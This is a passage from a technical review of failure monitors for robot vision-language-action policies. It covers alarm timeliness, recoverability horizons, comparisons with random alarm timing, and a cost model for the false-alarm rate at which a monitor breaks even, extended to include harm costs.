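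PREFAIL was also trained on failures, each labelled with the last moment when stopping could still prevent it, while FAIL-Detect learns only from successes. It would be better to compare PREFAIL with a classifier such as SAFE, trained on the same failures, or even with a simple rule that raises an alarm when the box has slid more than a centimetre. PREFAIL's precision and recall are still informative, but its lead over FAIL-Detect is little evidence of how it compares with a well-calibrated alternative.

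### New actions before it is too late

CheckVLA works with a π0.5-based policy that outputs 50 actions at a time and executes 10 a second. The policy therefore gets no new images for 5 seconds. If a cup slips out of the gripper after 1 second, the arm may continue its motion without the cup for the remaining 4 seconds.

A separate world model predicts what the cameras should show over the next few steps, given the robot's planned actions. If the real images keep differing from the predictions, the monitor raises an alarm and the policy computes new actions for the rest of the chunk. This takes about 0.3 seconds, or 3 steps, during which the robot continues with the old actions.

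The irreversibility time is the moment after which none of the repairs that Liu, Sun and colleagues tested can still make the task succeed. An alarm is timely if it comes after the problem begins and

alarm time + repair delay < irreversibility time.

Suppose an object slips at step 15, the alarm comes at step 20 and the new actions start at step 23. If the irreversibility time is step 36, the robot had 13 steps, or 1.3 seconds, to spare. The time budget for protecting a person has the same form, but its deadline is the time-to-harm rather than the last moment to save the task.

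Liu, Sun and colleagues disturbed 1,080 simulated kitchen runs, for example by knocking an object or moving the robot's base. They report timely alarms in 77.9% of failures, with about 1.3 seconds to spare, and false alarms in 4.8% of successful runs. When the world model could not use the robot's actions, timely alarms fell to 48.6% of failures. This is stronger evidence for action-conditioned prediction than ReAP's, because the study measured whether alarms left time to act.

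Far fewer runs were rescued in practice. With a single repair, CheckVLA's best method saved 16.9% of the runs that would have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. This gap is hard to explain if at least one of the tested repairs could still work after every timely alarm, because the rescue rates of the six repair methods add up to only 81%. Each method would need to have saved almost entirely different runs from the others.

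Part of the explanation may be that Liu, Sun and colleagues counted timely alarms only among recoverable failures. For the strongest disturbances, they report timely alarms for 82.0% of failures, although only 42.1% of failures were recoverable. If they counted this way, fewer than 77.9% of all failures got an alarm that could have helped.

To measure the harm from a slow response, Liu, Sun and colleagues also restarted the disturbed runs from the moment of the alarm and varied how long the repair took to compute. The robot could repair its actions more than once in this test.

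| Repair delay | 0 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 55.8% | 53.2% | 47.6% | 42.0% | 31.4% |

The robot succeeded in 34.0% of runs when it ignored the alarm and waited for its next regular chunk, slightly more often than when it responded to the alarm with a delay of 1 second.

The results were similar for failures that arose without a deliberate disturbance. Two people who had not seen the monitor's output marked the last recoverable moment in 186 such failures. CheckVLA's alarm came in time in 70.4% of them. In a separate set of reruns, CheckVLA turned 21.6% of the runs that would have failed into successes and raised the overall success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%. Replanning at regular intervals, with about the same number of calls to the policy, raised the success rate to 64.8%.

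Many of the failures that CheckVLA did not prevent were also due to lack of time. In a sample of 140 failures from the disturbed runs, annotators attributed 31.4% to a missed or late alarm and 23.6% to a situation that had become physically unrecoverable before the new actions could start. All of these tests were in simulation, and the failures were failed kitchen tasks rather than injuries.

### How long a failing run can still be saved

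RESCUE tests existing monitors. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran two policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (a faster, retrained version of OpenVLA), on simulated LIBERO tasks. Every 8 or 10 steps, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy so that they could return to any of these states and try different responses.

One response is to continue. The simulator adds small random changes to the arm's movements, so a run that failed once may succeed the next time. The other is a scripted recovery, in which the arm holds still, puts down whatever it is holding, pulls back and lets the policy try again. This takes 20 to 30 steps, and the original 220-step limit still applies.

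A state counts as recoverable if the chance of success from it is at least 50%. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so when there are four attempts, at least three must succeed. Borderline states get 16 attempts. The recoverability horizon is the latest saved state in the run that meets this standard. The experiment included 128,340 simulated attempts to finish a task from a saved state. In 3,000 checks, restoring a state reproduced the robot's original movement exactly.

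OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of 481 tasks on LIBERO-Plus, the version with altered conditions. Only 14 of those failures included a state from which the policy was likely to succeed by continuing. In the other 52, the policy was already likely to fail at the first saved state, so even an immediate alarm would not have helped a robot that could only continue with the same policy. With the scripted recovery as a second option, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable at some point.

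The scripted recovery also gave the robot more time. For the 13 failures recoverable both ways, the last intervention time was typically 40 steps later, or 2 seconds at 20 steps a second. The last intervention time therefore depends on the robot's fallback, and improving the fallback can help as much as raising the alarm sooner.

A fallback can also make things worse than letting the robot continue. With π0.5, continuing and the scripted recovery could each recover 25 of 55 failures, but the typical horizon was step 90 for continuing and step 70 for the script. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding heavy noise to its actions, continuing could recover 51 of 87 failures and the script only 41. The script probably does worse because it uses up time and makes the robot let go of objects it may have grasped correctly.

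For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the horizon under continuation was typically at step 44, about a fifth of the way through the time limit. In runs where the robot dropped an object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps (1.7 seconds) before the drop. A monitor that detects only visible mistakes would therefore often raise an alarm too late.

### Late alarms and random alarms

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested four kinds of monitor. One measures the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre, and another measures how jerky the commands are. The third resembles SAFE, and the fourth compares several action chunks that the policy generates for the same moment. When the robot's only option was to continue, each monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures where the alarm time and the horizon could be compared.

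An alarm at a random time would also usually be late. If the horizon is at step 44 of 220, a random alarm has an 80% chance of coming after it. For the recoverable failures in each OpenVLA-OFT setting, random alarms were late about 73% of the time. On LIBERO-Plus, the SAFE-style monitor's share of late alarms was within the range expected from random timing.

Compared with random alarms, a monitor that is late 73% of the time has shown no skill at timing, and one that is late 55% of the time has shown some. A robot that relies on either will still usually act too late. Without the random baseline, readers could not tell how much of the lateness comes from the monitor and how much comes from failures that become unrecoverable very early.

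### When a failure becomes recoverable again

A binary search works only if a run that becomes unrecoverable stays unrecoverable. Suppose a run fails at step 160 and is recoverable up to step 30, then again from step 91 to step 110. The search first tests step 80, where the run is not recoverable, so it then tests only earlier steps. It ends at step 30 and misses the later recoverable steps.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues re-examined 20 failures, making 32 attempts from every saved state. In 8 of the 20, the chance of success with the scripted recovery fell and later rose again, by more than random variation would explain. They found no such case when the robot simply continued. RESCUE avoids this problem because it tests every saved state and takes the last one that qualifies.

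These results concern a recovery movement, so they don't prove that PREFAIL's emergency stops behave the same way, but it seems possible. An abrupt stop might throw the box off while the tray is changing direction, but not slightly later, when the movement is smoother. PREFAIL's search could then set the time of the last useful stop too early and count some useful alarms as late.

Taking the last qualifying state also has a drawback, because an alarm can count as timely when the robot can't yet recover. In the example above, an alarm at step 60 comes before the horizon at step 110, but the robot would have to wait until step 91 to act.

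### When acting on an alarm is worth the cost

An alarm can come in time and still not be worth acting on if false alarms are frequent enough. In *Optimal decision making in robotic assembly and other trial-and-error tasks*, Watson and Correll (2023) modeled mathematically when a robot should abandon a failing attempt in order to save the most time. For monitors, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the false-alarm rate at which responding to every alarm is no better than never intervening. They assume that each alarm makes the robot stop, reset the scene and start again.

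They measure all costs in resets. One reset costs 1, and a typical successful run of 97 steps costs 0.1, so each step costs 0.1/97, or about 0.00103. The break-even false-alarm rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × S/K.

Here p is the share of runs that fail without a monitor, d is the share of those failures that set off an alarm, S is the gain from stopping a failed run early, and K is the loss from a false alarm.

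For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, p is 0.1372. The monitor that measures the time since the gripper last moved raises an alarm in 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133. Without the alarm, the run would continue until step 220, so the saving is

S = 0.00103 × (220 − 133) ≈ 0.090 resets.

The saving is small because the robot has to reset after a failure anyway. Stopping early saves only the rest of the failed attempt.

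A false alarm costs much more. It causes an unnecessary reset, which costs 1, and the robot then has to complete the task again from the start, which costs 0.297 on average, including any further failures. The robot does save the rest of the interrupted run. The average false alarm came at step 61.9 in a run that would have taken 116 steps, so this saving is 0.056. The total is

K = 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 ≈ 1.241 resets.

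One false alarm therefore cancels out the savings from about 14 detected failures. The break-even rate is

f* = 0.1372/0.8628 × 0.879 × 0.090/1.241 ≈ 1.01%.

The monitor's threshold was chosen to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Using the monitor added an average of 0.084 resets per completed task, an increase of 28%. With π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45%, and the actual rate was 7.04%.

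Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, false alarms would be tolerable in only about 3% of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT and a little over 2% with π0.5. Many of the monitors described above had target false-alarm rates of 5% or more.

None of the four kinds of monitor clearly reduced costs for either policy on LIBERO-Plus. For OpenVLA-OFT, a timer that stopped every run at step 168 did better than the monitor in the example, raising costs by only 0.004 resets, an increase that could be due to chance. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs.

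Across several test sets, the monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons using conventional measures of detection and timing, but in all 15 comparisons of cost they did no better than never intervening.

The outcome depends on how often the robot fails and how it responds to an alarm. The SAFE-style monitor reduced costs in three of six tests with the weakened policies, which failed more often and so gave it more to catch. When an alarm started the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, because a false alarm no longer meant losing the whole attempt.

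The value assigned to time is also an assumption, but it matters less. If the time for a typical successful run counts as half a reset instead of a tenth, the monitor in the example still adds 0.055 resets to each completed task.

### Adding a cost for harm

A more serious limitation of RESCUE for questions of safety is that all 262 of its failures are timeouts, in which the robot used up its 220 steps without finishing. The cost calculation doesn't include broken objects or injuries, so stopping a failure can save only time. This is reasonable for a robot that keeps missing a bowl, but if a robot might knock over a pan of hot oil, the main benefit of an alarm is preventing the accident.

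The formula can be extended to include this benefit. The extension is not part of RESCUE, and its harm costs are invented. Suppose every failure that the robot does not stop in time causes harm costing h resets, and a share q of the alarms on failing runs come in time to prevent it. The break-even rate becomes

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × (S + qh)/(K + h × p/(1 − p)).

The numerator now includes the harm prevented. The denominator is also larger, because a false alarm makes the robot restart the task, and the new attempt may end in harm. The table uses the same monitor and policy as before.

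| Cost of harm, in resets | Every alarm in time | Half in time | None in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 11% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 82% | 41% | 0.07% |

If a failure is as bad as 10 resets, the monitor would be worth using with false alarms in up to half of successful runs, provided every alarm on a failing run came in time. If only half of those alarms came in time, the limit would be a quarter of successful runs. The monitor's actual false alarm rate of 7.25% would be acceptable even if just 14% came in time. Ten resets equal about eight minutes of the robot's working time at 20 steps a second, which might be how long it takes to clean up a broken glass, and an injury would be far worse.

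The right-hand column shows the danger of a monitor that is always late. It prevents no harm, but each false alarm leads to another attempt, which could cause an accident. The more serious the harm, the fewer false alarms are acceptable from such a monitor.

As harm becomes more serious, the break-even rate approaches d × q, the share of all failures that the monitor stops in time. For this monitor, that share is 88% if every alarm is in time and 44% if half are. If a monitor raises false alarms on more than that share of successful runs, the robot will cause more harm per completed task than without it. This assumes that the robot always tries again and that stopping never causes harm, though stopping a walking humanoid can.

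Researchers can't determine q from RESCUE's timing results, because a robot that can't complete its task after step 44 may still have plenty of time to avoid hurting anyone, and one that has already hit someone's hand may still be able to finish its task. To measure q, they would need a search like PREFAIL's that looks for the latest point at which stopping the robot would prevent an injury, with a dummy or a force gauge in place of the person.
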